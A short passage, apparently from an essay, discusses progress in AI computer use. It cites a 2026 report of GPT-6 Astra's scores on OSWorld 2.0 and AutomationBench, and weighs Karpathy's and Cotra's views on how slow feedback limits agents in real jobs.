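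Computer use has improved quickly since then. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. But it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with several steps. Karpathy's estimate of a decade looks too long for well-specified software tasks, since agents can already do ones that are many hours long. It could still be right for an employee's whole job, where the agent has to learn from colleagues and may wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Developers can't get that feedback as quickly as they can run a set of tests, so the problem that worried Cotra in 2020 may still apply there.
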